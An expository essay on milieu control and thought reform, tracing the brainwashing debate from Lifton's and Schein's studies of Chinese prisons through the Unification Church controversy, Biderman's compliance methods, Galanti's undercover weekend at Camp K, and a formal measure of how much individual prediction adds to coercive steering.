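# Milieu control in cults and coercive groups: steering people without predicting them individually

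## Thought reform, cults and the dispute over brainwashing

Milieu control is control of a person's communication, social contact and daily routine by whoever runs the setting the person lives in. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, used the term more narrowly, for control of communication, including a person's communication with himself. He had encountered the practice in his research on Communist China, where prisons and colleges tried to remake the beliefs of the people in them. In the 1970s parents, therapists and lawyers used his account to explain why young Americans were joining unfamiliar religious groups. Most sociologists who studied those groups thought the explanation was wrong, and the two sides have never resolved their disagreement.

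### Thought reform in China

The Chinese Communist Party called its programme *szu-hsiang kai-tsao*, translated as "thought reform" or "ideological remolding". Lifton found the same two elements wherever the party ran it: confession, in which people exposed and renounced the evil in their past, and re-education, which was supposed to turn them into good Communists. The programme was aimed mainly at the Chinese themselves, and party workers applied it in universities, government offices, peasant associations and prisons across the country. Westerners heard mostly about its use on prisoners of war in Korea.

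The Chinese Communist Party reasoned that the old society had left "ideological poisons" in everyone who grew up in it. In a 1942 speech to party members, Mao Zedong compared the remedy to surgery for appendicitis, in which the doctor cuts to save the patient. Lifton thought it essential to understand that the officials in charge saw the process as therapy, though he considered it coercion.

The social psychologist Edgar Schein (1960), in *Brainwashing*, traced the Chinese Communists' preference for reforming people to the party's years of weakness. Other Communist parties had mostly preferred to eliminate their enemies. Mao was building a revolution on peasants, whom Marxist doctrine counted as the wrong class, so he had to assume that people could learn the right outlook whatever class they were born into. His guerrillas had to win over the villagers they depended on for food, and they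 refilled their ranks with captured enemy soldiers. By the 1940s the party was using an established method on its own members: group discussion, compulsory self-criticism, approval for those who exposed their own faults, and the threat of expulsion for those who would not.

After taking power in 1949, the party extended this method to the whole country. Study groups of ten or twelve met in villages, factories, schools and jails. Each member wrote an autobiography (people who could not write dictated theirs to a scribe), and the group searched it for reactionary tendencies. Members had to voice their doubts about the official view, and everyone else then had to argue them out of those doubts. The revolutionary universities, which trained party workers, compressed the process into several months, and a student might confirm his new identity by publicly denouncing his father. Schein judged the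 results uneven. Visitors were struck by how alike everyone looked and spoke, but a burst of criticism followed as soon as Mao invited it in his "Hundred Flowers" speech, and defectors described groups whose members took part without conviction.

Chinese authorities arrested several hundred European and American missionaries, businessmen and professionals, but Schein doubted that they arrested any of them to reform them. Chinese prisons routinely put inmates through reform. Guards placed the newcomer in a cell with Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform and believed that the whole cell could advance only if he did. Usually nobody told him the charges, so he had to discover his crime with the cell's help and then confess it. Soviet interrogators had traditionally isolated prisoners, whereas the Chinese method relied on constant contact with cellmates. Schein estimated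 that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners experienced this method in full, because many prisons ran it badly and some prisoners were held in solitary confinement or with other "reactionaries".

### How the word "brainwashing" spread

The Chinese phrase *xinao*, "to wash the brain", is older than the Communist Party. The legal historian Ryan Mitchell found it among late imperial reformers who wanted to rid their countrymen of stale tradition (*China and the Political Myth of 'Brainwashing'*, Made in China Journal, 2019). An essayist in 1899 proposed washing "millennia of dregs and filth" from the nation's brain matter, and in a science-fiction story of 1904 the heroine opens brain-washing institutes to awaken the country. In these texts, washing the brain meant a kind of enlightenment. Mitchell found no sign that the phrase ever named a particular Communist technique.

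The word "brainwashing" took on its present meaning in the American press. Edward Hunter, a journalist, published an article in the *Miami Daily News* on 24 September 1950 about "brain-washing" tactics that forced Chinese people into the Communist Party, and in 1951 the book *Brain-washing in Red China*. Hunter had worked in wartime intelligence and afterwards with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), according to the historian Daniel Pick in *The history of brainwashing*. Massimo Introvigne, in *Brainwashing*, goes further, treating Hunter's journalism as cover and the word as part of a CIA propaganda campaign. Hunter was vague about how the method worked, and Pick quotes him likening it to witchcraft, with incantations, trances and potions.

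The word "brainwashing" became popular despite being vague. Some American prisoners of war in Korea had signed peace petitions and confessed to germ warfare, a few had refused to come home, and the public wanted to know how this could happen. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said in 1953 that a brain under Communist influence became a phonograph, playing whatever disc an outsider put on it. People soon used the word much more broadly. The CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* lists mass education, Soviet thought control, interrogation methods and the intensive re-education of a few individuals among its uses. Lifton collected more far-fetched examples, including a prominent American woman who returned from Moscow convinced that the Russians were brainwashing expectant mothers into natural childbirth.

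The researchers who interviewed the released prisoners largely rejected the term "brainwashing". Lifton wrote that it implied an irresistible, magical method of total control, and that thought reform was nothing of the kind. In *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) found no evidence of the link to Ivan Pavlov's experiments on conditioning in dogs that many commentators had assumed. They replaced "brainwashing" with "coercive persuasion", meaning unusually intense and prolonged persuasion in a situation from which the person cannot escape. The captors used force to hold the prisoner and make him listen, but they still had to persuade him.

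### Whom Lifton and Schein studied

Almost everything later writers said about thought reform rests on two small sets of interviews. Lifton interviewed forty people in Hong Kong over seventeen months in 1954 and 1955. Twenty-five were Westerners whom the Chinese had just released from prison and expelled. Thirteen of these were missionaries (twelve Catholic priests and a Protestant minister), and the rest included four businessmen, two journalists, two physicians and a sea captain. He typically spent fifteen to twenty hours with each, starting within days of the border crossing, before they had time to reshape the story in their own minds. He visited many of them again three or four years later. The other fifteen were Chinese intellectuals who had gone through reform in universities or revolutionary colleges. He needed an interpreter for eleven of them.

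Schein's team studied American civilians whom the Chinese had imprisoned between 1950 and 1956. They interviewed fifteen, some three to five years after the prisoners came home, and also used memoirs, government documents and the observations of others. They looked for people who had experienced the full pressure of prison reform and had either changed their beliefs or held out. They said the sample was not representative and asked readers to treat their conclusions as hypotheses.

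Material like this shows what the treatment consisted of and the stages by which a person gave way, but it cannot supply a success rate. Schein's team chose its fifteen subjects partly by how they had turned out, so the proportion of converts among them reflects that selection. Lifton's Chinese subjects had left the mainland, often because they had reacted badly to thought reform, while people the programme had won over were presumably still in China, where he could not interview them. Neither study had a comparison group of similar people who went through prison without thought reform, which matters because hunger, fear and isolation might account for a good part of what the prisoners described. Nearly all the successful cases among Westerners came from one prison in Peking, where Schein thought the staff were unusually skilled.

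Captivity also limits the findings. Every Western subject was a prisoner, and the Chinese subjects lived under a government that could punish them. The interviews therefore don't show how the same group pressures would affect someone who is free to leave.

### New religions and deprogrammers

That gap became important when the idea of brainwashing moved from Communism to religion. Introvigne credits this move first to the British psychiatrist William Sargant, who argued that the established churches had been brainwashing people long before the Communists did. Religious readers disliked this argument. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Margaret Singer reached a much larger audience with a later version because she accused only cults of brainwashing.

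By then a large number of young people in the West, many of them well educated and from comfortable families, had joined groups that baffled their parents. Sociologists call these groups new religious movements because "cult" is pejorative. The Unification Church, whose members outsiders called "Moonies", drew the most press attention in the United States. Sun Myung Moon had founded it in South Korea in 1954. He taught that he had come to complete Jesus's unfinished work, and his church became famous for mass weddings at which he married couples he had often matched himself. Committed members commonly lived together and worked for the movement full time. James Richardson (1993), in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, estimated that the church probably had no more than 10,000 American members at its height and 2,000 to 3,000 by the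 time he wrote.

Brainwashing gave parents a way to explain a son or daughter's sudden change of life without believing that the child had wanted it. It also suggested a cure. From the early 1970s some parents hired "deprogrammers", who seized the member, often by force, and held him until he renounced the group. Because the members were usually legal adults, parents also pressed legislatures and courts for custody of their grown children. In the preface to the 1989 edition of his book, which he had not written as a manual, Lifton recalled hearing that deprogrammers were using his chapter on ideological totalism, and then that cult leaders were studying the same chapter, ostensibly to keep their groups clear of the patterns in it.

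On 18 November 1978 more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them from cyanide. The sociologist Eileen Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes how the deaths changed how the public saw every new religion, although anti-cult groups had never featured Jones's People's Temple in their literature before the deaths. In early 1979 a survey of Washington residents included an invented cult in its list. One respondent in ten claimed to have heard of it, and over a quarter disapproved of it. Almost a third said they would be willing to see cult members forced back to their families.

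### Psychologists against sociologists

Barker reports that opinion split mostly by profession, with exceptions on both sides. Psychologists and psychiatrists tended to see membership as something a group had done to a helpless victim. Sociologists tended to dismiss this view, and Barker pointed out that the large majority of visitors to Unification Church workshops never joined.

The two professions disagreed partly because they listened to different people. Supporters of the brainwashing thesis relied mainly on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Several studies found that deprogrammed members condemned their old groups far more strongly than those who had left voluntarily. Richardson attributes this partly to the deprogrammers, who usually taught their captives the brainwashing theory as part of the treatment. Sociologists spent more of their time with current members,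 but believers have their own motives for saying they chose freely, and people whose surroundings had in fact shaped their choice might well say the same. Testimony from either group therefore can't settle the question.

Researchers also disagreed about how much of the Chinese research applied to cults, since recruits to the Unification Church were not locked up. Singer and others answered that psychological coercion, through affection, guilt and group pressure, could control people more effectively than physical confinement. Richardson calls these "second generation" brainwashing theories and objects that they treat people as robots, which Lifton and Schein never did. He is right about that, but his suggestion that Lifton was uncomfortable with applying his work to cults at all is less convincing. Although Lifton objected to using it as a legal weapon, in 1989 he listed patterns similar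 to thought reform among the features that identify a cult.

Richardson's other main argument is that these movements stayed small and lost members quickly, which powerful techniques should have prevented. This is a strong objection to claims that a method is irresistible, but a much weaker one to claims that it fails with most people and retains a few.

Few participants in the dispute were disinterested. Scholars testified as paid experts on both sides of lawsuits. The Unification Church sponsored academic conferences, and Barker was among those who publicly defended attending them. In *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (2019), Stephen Kent and Lindquist blame some of the deadlock on such entanglements and some on the word itself. They reviewed later exchanges, including one between the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki and the psychologist Dick Anthony,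 and found the participants unclear whether "brainwashing" meant a condition of a person's mind or a programme that an organisation runs. The distinction matters because an organisation can run such a programme with everyone it recruits and still change hardly anyone's mind.

### What the psychologists' association and the court decided

In 1983 the American Psychological Association set up a task force under Singer on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. In May 1987 the association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology declined to accept the task force's report, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed critical approach, and warned the task force members not to imply that the association supported it. The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. Its memorandum was therefore not a scientific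 verdict that the brainwashing thesis is false, though opponents of the thesis have often cited it as one.

In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a criminal case in a federal trial court in California, Steven Fishman pleaded insanity to mail fraud charges and blamed thought reform by the Church of Scientology, of which he had been a member. His lawyers wanted Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe to testify about it. The judge excluded their thought-reform testimony because the theory, as applied to religious groups that do not hold people by force, lacked general acceptance among the relevant scientists. He ruled only on whether a jury could hear the testimony. He did not find that such influence is impossible, and he did not have to decide what, if anything, Scientology had done to Fishman. The ruling did not bind other courts, but it helped the sceptics, who, as Introvigne recounts,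 went on to win important legal victories during the 1990s.

The argument was mostly about whether a convert had acted of his own free will, because lawyers needed to know that. The practice in the Chinese prisons raises a question that is easier to test: can a controller steer a person by arranging the surroundings, without knowing in advance how that person will react? The authorities there used much the same routine of the cell, the autobiography and daily criticism on a French doctor as on an American student. The cell leader reported how the prisoner was responding and got advice on what to do next. Nothing in Schein's description suggests that anyone first worked out how the prisoner would respond.

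## The parts of milieu control: information, contact, routine and language

Breaking milieu control into parts makes it easier to compare places that look as different as a Chinese prison cell and a Californian summer camp. Checking which parts appear in both helps show whether the people running them were doing the same thing.

### Lifton's definition and his other themes

In chapter 22 of his book, Lifton addressed a question he said kept coming up, whether some other setting was "just like brainwashing". He answered with eight themes he thought would be present in any environment of "ideological totalism", meaning one whose leaders claim to possess the whole truth. The first theme is milieu control in his narrow sense, the control of communication, which he called the current "upon which all else depends". Communication here includes everything people see, hear, read, write or express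 in dealing with the outside world, and also what they tell themselves.

Nobody can hear a prisoner's thoughts, so his communication with himself can only be controlled indirectly. The people in charge can fill his hours, punish any doubt he voices, and teach him a vocabulary with no neutral word for the thing he doubts. Janja Lalich's *Thought-Reform System* (2024), a short guide to Lifton's themes, describes the result as a person who no longer struggles over what is true and so spends no time on doubts. Lifton was less sure, because he thought forced confession created new secrets, many of them resentments and doubts about the movement, and that people fought constantly with themselves over which ones to give up.

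Lifton also wrote that milieu control never becomes absolute, because the people who carry it out pick up outside information and pass it on. Singer claimed in *The process of brainwashing* that thought reform usually gives a person or group almost limitless control over its subjects for a time. Lifton's interviews don't support a claim that strong.

Milieu control doesn't have to be secret. The officials Lifton described thought it just and necessary and saw no reason to hide it. People undergoing reform knew that someone was reporting, but often didn't know who was reporting what to whom.

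His other seven themes are these:

- In mystical manipulation, leaders provoke particular feelings and actions in a way that makes them seem spontaneous, and justify it by a higher purpose.
- The demand for purity divides the world into good and evil and keeps people striving for a perfection nobody can reach, so that they feel guilty and ashamed.
- The cult of confession is an endless requirement to expose one's faults, including invented ones.
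- A "sacred science" is a doctrine that members may not question and that leaders present as scientifically exact.
- Loading the language means replacing ordinary discussion with stock phrases.
- Doctrine over person means that a member whose experience contradicts the doctrine has to reinterpret the experience.
- In the dispensing of existence, the group decides who has a right to exist and who does not.

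Lifton argued that the other seven themes depended on control of communication, but he did not test this. The claim is plausible, since a demand for purity is much weaker if the member goes home every weekend to people who think he is already decent. But Lifton drew the themes from Chinese thought reform, where all eight occurred together, so he could not observe what the other seven could do alone.

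In his discussion of purity, Lifton granted that people differ a great deal in how readily they feel guilt and shame. He thought the difference could only be one of degree, because both feelings are basic to being human. If so, a controller could make the same demand of everyone, without knowing them individually, and expect it to influence nearly all of them at least somewhat.

### What the controller does

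Lifton's themes describe an atmosphere, but a list of what the people in charge do is more useful for comparing settings. Most of their actions concern outside information, social contact, time and sleep, language, or approval.

Groups control outside information by keeping out newspapers, letters and critics, or by keeping the person somewhere these don't reach. He may still doubt a claim, but he has nothing to check it against. ICSA Today, a magazine of the International Cultic Studies Association, distinguishes physical control, such as life in a remote compound, from functional control, such as moving people around so often that they only deal with other members. It takes less effort to leave outside sources within reach and discredit them by teaching that outsiders lack the revelation needed to understand the group. Recruiters can also leave things out. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter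 heard from Unification Church members around the United States that in the early 1970s the church had brought in about half its new members by deception. These methods rely on a barrier around the group or a story about outsiders, so the controller doesn't have to know what a given recruit would have read.

Social contact matters because a friend can say "that sounds odd to me" about something that happened to the newcomer yesterday, and a friend's opinion carries more weight than a newspaper's. Aeon's *How cult leaders brainwash followers for total control* reports that Lifton, Singer and the sociologist John Lofland agree that separating people from their earlier connections is the essence of the process. Controllers either cut the newcomer off from existing friends or prevent friendships with other doubters. Schein and colleagues describe how the Chinese broke up the social structure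 of the prisoner group in the Korean prison camps.

With volunteers, this takes a lot of reliable members to keep every guest company, and it can break down quickly. One participant in a seven-day Unification workshop at Barrytown, in New York State, joined four others who met secretly in the small hours to smoke and compare notes. Within two days they were openly refusing to cooperate with the workshop's "buddy system" and demanding some time for free conversation. When he insisted on leaving at the end of the week, members promised to call him a taxi but never did. He called one himself, and when it arrived his backpack was "lost". The five participants' unsupervised talk, and the small revolt it started, are an example of the "noise" Lifton had in mind.

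Time and sleep are simpler to manage. Those in charge fill the timetable and shorten the night, leaving the person without the time or energy to think things over. Some psychologists have suggested that a tired member eventually finds it too much effort to keep questioning whether the doctrine is correct, and stops. This hypothesis comes from general research on attention, not from measurements of tired cult members.

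Moon's own instructions for training church workers survive in TP Legacy's *How to train members and make the Kingdom of Heaven*, part of an online archive of his speeches. He wanted four lectures a day. One ran from 6:30 to 8:30 in the morning, before breakfast, and others from 12:30 to 2:30 and from 4:30 to 6:00, with recruiting in between. In a sermon about a 100-day course, also in the TP Legacy collection, he said that new and returning trainees should study, eat and attend lectures in the same way, and that the purpose was to correct their ways of thinking. He asked for no tailoring at all. (These courses were for people who had already joined.)

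Lifton wrote most about language. He said that language in a totalist setting is characterized by the "thought-terminating cliché", a short, easily remembered phrase that people use to both start and finish an analysis. His example is "bourgeois mentality", which was used to condemn a Chinese student's wish to express himself, explore another idea or hear both sides of a political question. Other phrases, such as "progressive" and "proletarian standpoint", were used for whatever was considered good. The New York Review of Books described a young Unification Church member named Chris who had two of the church's slogans, "No More Concepts" and "Smash Out Doubt", written on his knuckles in indelible ink.

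A person who speaks only in the group's stock phrases cannot state an objection without condemning himself. For this, the leaders need a fixed vocabulary and enough people repeating it. Lifton thought that this immensely narrowed a person's capacity for thinking and feeling, and he quoted one of his Chinese subjects, Hu, who said that using the same pattern of words for so long makes you "feel chained". But Lifton's own evidence is mixed, because he also described people who repeated the expected clichés in public and searched in private for better words. They could hardly have done so if they had lost the ability to think outside the jargon. Every group has some jargon, as he acknowledged, and coercive groups differ in degree.

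Approval is the only one of the five that gives the newcomer something. Its best-known form is "love-bombing", showering a potential recruit with praise, affection and attention. Members learned it as a technique. Barker collected examples during her fieldwork, some of which The Spectator (1984) quoted in a review of her book. In Liverpool someone told her she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". The newcomer loses the freedom to hold back without consequence, because after a day of warmth she will notice a cool response. Approval works through feedback, so it requires more attention to the individual than a timetable or a locked gate does. Members have to see what she has just done before they can reward it, but they don't have to predict what she will do, provided they agree on what to reward.

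### Biderman's list and Schein's stages

Two older schemes, both based on prisoners of the Chinese, divide the same material differently. Albert Biderman's *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957) reported on the 235 American airmen whom the Chinese returned after the Korean War. About half had faced some attempt to extort a false confession. From long interviews with them, Biderman compiled a list of eight methods for making a prisoner compliant.

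| Biderman's method | What captors did | Effect, in Biderman's judgement | Corresponding lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Solitary confinement, or isolation of a small group | Removes social support, makes the prisoner dependent on the interrogator | Social contact |
| Monopolisation of perception | Bare cell, darkness or bright light, monotonous food | Removes stimuli that compete with the captor's | Outside information |
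| Induced debilitation and exhaustion | Semi-starvation, sleep loss, prolonged interrogation | Weakens the ability to resist | Time and sleep |
| Threats | Threats of death, endless isolation or harm to family | Creates anxiety and despair | None |
| Occasional indulgences | Favours, promises, rewards for partial compliance | Gives a motive to comply, prevents adjustment to deprivation | Approval |
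| Demonstrating omnipotence and omniscience | Acting as though cooperation were certain | Suggests that resistance is futile | None |
| Degradation | Filth, insults, denial of privacy | Makes resisting cost more self-respect than giving in | Approval, withdrawn |
| Enforcing trivial demands | Forced writing, minute rules | Builds a habit of compliance | Time and sleep |

Biderman put a question mark after "purposes" in the heading of his column of effects because he had inferred the purposes from what happened to the victims and suspected that the captors saw things differently. He insisted that the list contained nothing new, since police and inquisitors had used the same methods for centuries.

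Biderman deliberately left out physical torture. Captors who used violence while trying to extract a confession were especially likely to fail completely. The exception was making a man stand or sit at attention for very long periods, in one extreme case day and night for a week with only brief rests. A man being beaten is in a contest with his captor, but a man standing at attention is inflicting the pain on himself, and as long as he keeps standing he is accepting that his captor could do something worse. Biderman found that the interrogators usually didn't have permission to do much worse.

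Biderman treated language separately from the eight methods, under what he called shaping compliance. Once a prisoner was willing to comply, he still had to learn what to say, and the interrogators seldom told him. Like the civilians in Chinese prisons, he had to work out his own "crimes". He then had to draw on his own life to invent details, make them fit what other prisoners were inventing, and phrase everything as a repentant American war criminal would. Some men failed to comply because they couldn't work out what their captors wanted. For many others, finally understanding what was wanted was one of the few satisfactions available.

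The prisoner, rather than the controller, did a good deal of predicting in those rooms. Lifton noticed the same thing in people who had stopped trusting the system. They became sensitive to every cue and expert at anticipating pressure, which he called "the psychology of the pawn". A controller who rewards and punishes consistently can leave people to do much of the work of adapting themselves to the programme.

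Schein wanted to explain how beliefs change, which Biderman's methods for producing compliance don't cover. He and his colleagues borrowed a scheme from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, with stages of unfreezing, changing and refreezing. In unfreezing, nobody around the person confirms his beliefs or his picture of himself any longer, he feels guilty or anxious, and he comes to think that changing would be a safe way out. In changing, he takes up a new outlook, often by identifying with someone who already has it, such as a cellmate in a Chinese prison. In refreezing, the new outlook settles into the rest of his personality and the people who matter to him confirm it.

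Nearly all of Biderman's methods belong to unfreezing, as does cutting off information, friends and sleep. Changing depends on company and language, because the person needs someone to copy and words for the new beliefs. Refreezing depends on continued approval from the same company for as long as the belief is supposed to last. *Extreme Influence*, an encyclopedia entry on coercive persuasion, lists mechanisms that fit these stages quite well: an attack on the person's sense of self, interaction with peers, the target's bonds with his controllers and peers, and control of communication. If Schein was right about refreezing, a convert who goes home to people who reject his new beliefs should lose many of those beliefs.

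The scheme is too easy to apply after the fact. Anyone who changed his mind can be said to have unfrozen, and if he later changed it back, he can be said not to have refrozen, so no outcome could count against the scheme when it is used this way. The stages are more useful as a checklist of what a controller would have to arrange.

### A weekend at Camp K

The parts of milieu control are easiest to see working together in a setting where nobody was locked up. *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984) describes a weekend at Camp K, a Unification Church training camp in the mountains of northern California. Galanti, an anthropologist researching deprogramming, went undercover, posing as a third-grade teacher who had come across the church by chance.

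On Friday evening she walked into the church's centre on Bush Street in San Francisco. Someone immediately asked whether she understood that this was the Unification Church and that they followed the Reverend Moon. She watched a videotape about Moon and signed a release naming the church. The branch had been notorious for hiding this affiliation, and its new honesty lowered her guard. Members joked about brainwashing four or five times that evening. When she asked why, her assigned companion, a "spiritual father" called John, told her that people often accused them of it. Over the weekend she heard several times that outsiders were too cynical to believe that anyone could be this happy. The members were bringing up the accusation and answering it before a guest could raise it herself.

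Nobody woke her on either morning, and she got up at about 8:30 or 9, when she was tired of lying in bed. But guests at Camp K did not always have the time before breakfast to themselves. Barker (2018) recalled in *The Unification Church* that during her fieldwork there, members asked the guests each morning to recount their dreams, then told them what the dreams really meant. Food was plentiful, with three meals and about two snacks a day.

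Guests heard three lectures a day, each lasting an hour to an hour and a half. Everyone sang cheerful songs to a guitar immediately before and after each lecture, so that guests went in and came out feeling good. Members called out "yeah!" at the important points. Galanti silently criticized the arguments. She thought the lectures were pitched at third-grade children, and she found the beliefs interesting as an anthropologist but personally ridiculous. Guests spent the rest of the day on volleyball, songs, poems and group sessions.

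The members' control over what anyone heard was greatest in the small discussion groups. Galanter observed a two-day workshop where leaders discouraged conversation that strayed from the set themes. The balance of members and guests in each group also let the leaders suppress deviant opinions, often before anyone had expressed them. Galanti's account shows how this can happen without anyone correcting or even disagreeing with the speaker. On Saturday night, her group went round the circle saying what each person had liked best about the day. Others named the lecture on Moon or the film about the church. Galanti had liked the volleyball best, but she thought saying so would make her sound shallow. She said instead that she had enjoyed meeting a lot of really nice people, which was also true, though less so. Guests further round the circle would then have heard one more approved answer.

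The praise was just as steady. Galanti had mentioned that she liked to dance, so when the groups prepared for a talent show, her group urged her to choreograph its number. She had about five minutes to invent a dance and teach it to fifteen people. She thought the dance was rather silly, but at least a dozen people told her that evening and the next day how great it was, and she enjoyed hearing it. One morning a member called Jane told her she was one of the most open people Jane had ever met, with no defences at all. Galanti recognised this as love-bombing at the time but still half believed it.

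Jane was talking to Galanti, who had come under a false identity to study her. John also stressed how alike he and Galanti were, since he had been a school teacher too, but she found this too obvious and it didn't work. The members didn't know who their guest was or why she had come, but some of their attention still had the effect they wanted, because most people like to hear that they are open and that they dance well.

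By Sunday she had become attached to two of the women and felt guilty about deceiving them. The friend who collected her was a former member, and almost the first thing she told him was that she'd had a great time and needed reminding what was so bad about the Moonies. She realised how much had slipped her mind only the next day, when she talked to a former deprogrammer. She had forgotten the long hours of street fund-raising and the poverty of ordinary members, among other things. Guests who wanted more could go on to a seven-day seminar. Galanter's *Psychological induction into the large-group* followed a sequence of workshops that totalled 21 days, though most guests stopped after the first two days.

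This account comes from one unusual visitor, who had thirteen years of college behind her and was monitoring herself for signs of brainwashing. Other guests had a harder time. ICSA's *Coping with Triggers* cites a newspaper reporter who infiltrated a Unification camp, arrived at 3 a.m. and had to get up at 6:30 for calisthenics. The contrast between the two visits suggests that the church did not depend on short nights.

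Galanti's weekend also poses a problem for Lifton's claim that everything else depends on control of communication. She had read the critics beforehand, but the members' company and approval made what she had read stop mattering to her for the weekend. One could reply that the members controlled her communication with herself, by keeping her so busy and so well liked that she never thought about what she had read. That may be right, but if distraction counts as control of communication, very little could count as evidence against the claim.

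### Argument, advertising, defaults and institutions

Someone who argues gives reasons and leaves the listener free to look for better ones elsewhere. Much of what happened at Camp K was argument in this sense, and Galanti thought it was the weakest part. An advertiser may give no reasons, but he only adds a message to surroundings he doesn't control. The viewer also sees competitors' advertisements and can ask a neighbour who bought the product. The Spectator's reviewer described love-bombing and constant company as every salesman's techniques on a larger scale. The comparison fits the flattery, but a salesman can't normally keep a customer away from all his friends for a weekend.

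A default option is the outcome people get if they do nothing. For example, an employer may enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. The employer shapes one decision, often very effectively, without knowing anything about the individual employee. She can still read what she likes about pensions and discuss them with anyone. Milieu control shapes many decisions at once, as well as the conversations in which members might reconsider them.

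The closest related concept is the total institution, which the sociologist Erving Goffman described in *Asylums* (1961) as a place where many people in the same situation live and work together under formal administration, cut off from the wider society for a considerable time. They do everything in one place, under one authority, on a fixed timetable and in a group whose members are all treated alike. Goffman had done fieldwork in a large mental hospital in Washington, and he also classed prisons, barracks, boarding schools and monasteries as total institutions.

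The concepts of milieu control and the total institution overlap but are not the same. A prison that locks people up but otherwise lets them read, write and talk as they please is a total institution with fairly weak milieu control. A group whose members hold ordinary jobs and live in city flats can exercise strong milieu control if they spend every evening together and have dropped their old friends.

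A monastery fits the definition of milieu control about as well as any group does. A bell divides the day, the superior may limit letters and visits, and the monks share a doctrine and a vocabulary for their faults. The superior has this control even over a monk who knowingly chose the life, though people who dislike this conclusion usually cite that choice as an objection. Consent and the freedom to leave affect whether the control is acceptable. They also distinguish the monastery from the Barrytown workshop with its missing taxi, since Roman Catholic orders require at least a year as a novice and then at least three years under temporary vows before anyone can take permanent ones.

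Military boot camps also use milieu control, for a few weeks. Instructors control sleep, meals, dress, contact with home and much of what recruits say, and they rarely give approval. They aim to change how recruits see themselves as well as how they behave. But the course ends on a known date and has a narrower purpose than thought reform. Drill sergeants want obedience and solidarity, and can mostly leave recruits' religious and economic views alone.

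After a month of fieldwork in a Guatemalan village, Galanti could no longer remember her husband's voice. She had become so used to local prices that $30 for a fine weaving seemed too expensive, though something similar would have cost over $100 at home. Her information, company and routine had all changed, and her judgement had changed with them. This isn't milieu control as defined here, because nobody was controlling her surroundings, but the effect on her was of the same kind. Galanti concluded that cults use ordinary socialisation, the process by which children learn to live in their society.

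Staff on an ordinary hospital ward decide when patients eat and sleep and when visitors may come. Patients keep their telephones and newspapers, and nobody minds what they think about politics, so the staff control their routine and little else. A residential treatment centre for troubled young people can control much more. Its staff may have a good reason to discourage contact with a harmful home for the first few weeks. But if the centre is remote and the staff come to regard all parents as part of the illness, they can dismiss any parent's objection to the treatment as a symptom, and no outside opinion of the treatment reaches the resident.

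## What it means to steer someone without predicting them

The people who run a prison or a training camp always know something about people. Hosts at Camp K knew that guests enjoy praise, and Chinese prison officials knew that a man finds it hard to hold out against everyone in his cell. Nobody could seriously claim that they steered people while knowing nothing about them. To find a claim worth testing, it helps to separate four kinds of knowledge:

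- General knowledge is what holds of people as such, for example that most of them dislike disagreeing alone.
- A success rate is how often a method works in some population. A recruiter who has counted that one guest in ten comes back for a second weekend knows the rate, even if he can't tell which guest it will be.
- An individual model is a representation of one particular person that predicts how that person will respond to different treatments. A host with a good model of Galanti would have known beforehand that she would enjoy compliments on her dancing and see through John's talk of how alike they were.
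- Observed reactions are what the person has said and done so far.

Steering someone without predicting them individually means steering them without a model of that particular person. The controller may still know a lot of psychology, keep statistics and watch the person closely.

The line between watching someone and modelling them is blurry. A host who sees a guest frown and changes the subject is only reacting. If she concludes that the guest resents authority and plans tomorrow's conversation around that, she has started to build a model, though perhaps a poor one. A record of reactions becomes a model when somebody uses it to predict the response to something they haven't tried yet.

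### Yield, reliability and the value of prediction

People mean different things by "it works," and some notation helps separate them. Let p(t, e) be the chance that a person of type t does what the controller wants in environment e. The environment includes the controller's own approach, such as being warm or arguing. People are of the same type if they would all respond with the same chances, and if people differ enough, each person can be a separate type.

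The yield of an environment is the average of p(t, e) over everyone exposed to it. Reliability on a named person is p(t, e) for that one person, whom somebody has picked out in advance. The value of prediction is

E_t[max_e p(t, e)] − max_e E_t[p(t, e)]

where E_t means the average over types and max_e means the best available environment. The first term is the success rate of a controller who knows everyone's type and gives each person whatever suits him best. The second is the best rate he can get by treating everyone the same.

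Health economists use a subtraction of the same form to decide whether research is worth paying for. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes the difference as an upper limit on what anyone could gain from new information, and notes that information has value only if it changes the decision. Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, applied this reasoning to differences between patients. *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* defines the resulting measure as the benefit patients lose when doctors choose the treatment that is best on average. The arithmetic is the same for a controller, who, unlike a doctor, may not want what is good for the person.

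In an invented example, half of a population is type A and half is type B. In the open setting, guests go home every night and talk to anyone they like. In the closed setting, they stay at a camp and talk only to members.

| Setting | Approach | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Warmth for everyone | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Open | Argument for everyone | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
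| Open | Whichever suits the person | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Closed | Warmth for everyone | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Closed | Argument for everyone | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| Closed | Whichever suits the person | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.675 |

In the open setting, a recruiter succeeds with 60% of guests if he knows each one's type and 35% if he doesn't, so the value of prediction is 0.25. In the closed setting, the figures are 67.5% and 65%, and the value of prediction falls to 0.025. A recruiter who doesn't know his guests' types gains more from closing the camp (30 percentage points) than from learning their types in the open setting (25 points).

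The numbers are invented, so they show only that this pattern is possible. We would need evidence about a real group to know whether it produced the pattern.

A low value of prediction also doesn't mean the method works. If warmth and argument each succeed with 5% of people, whatever their type, knowing a person's type doesn't help the recruiter choose between them. The value of prediction is then zero, but the recruiter still fails nearly every time.

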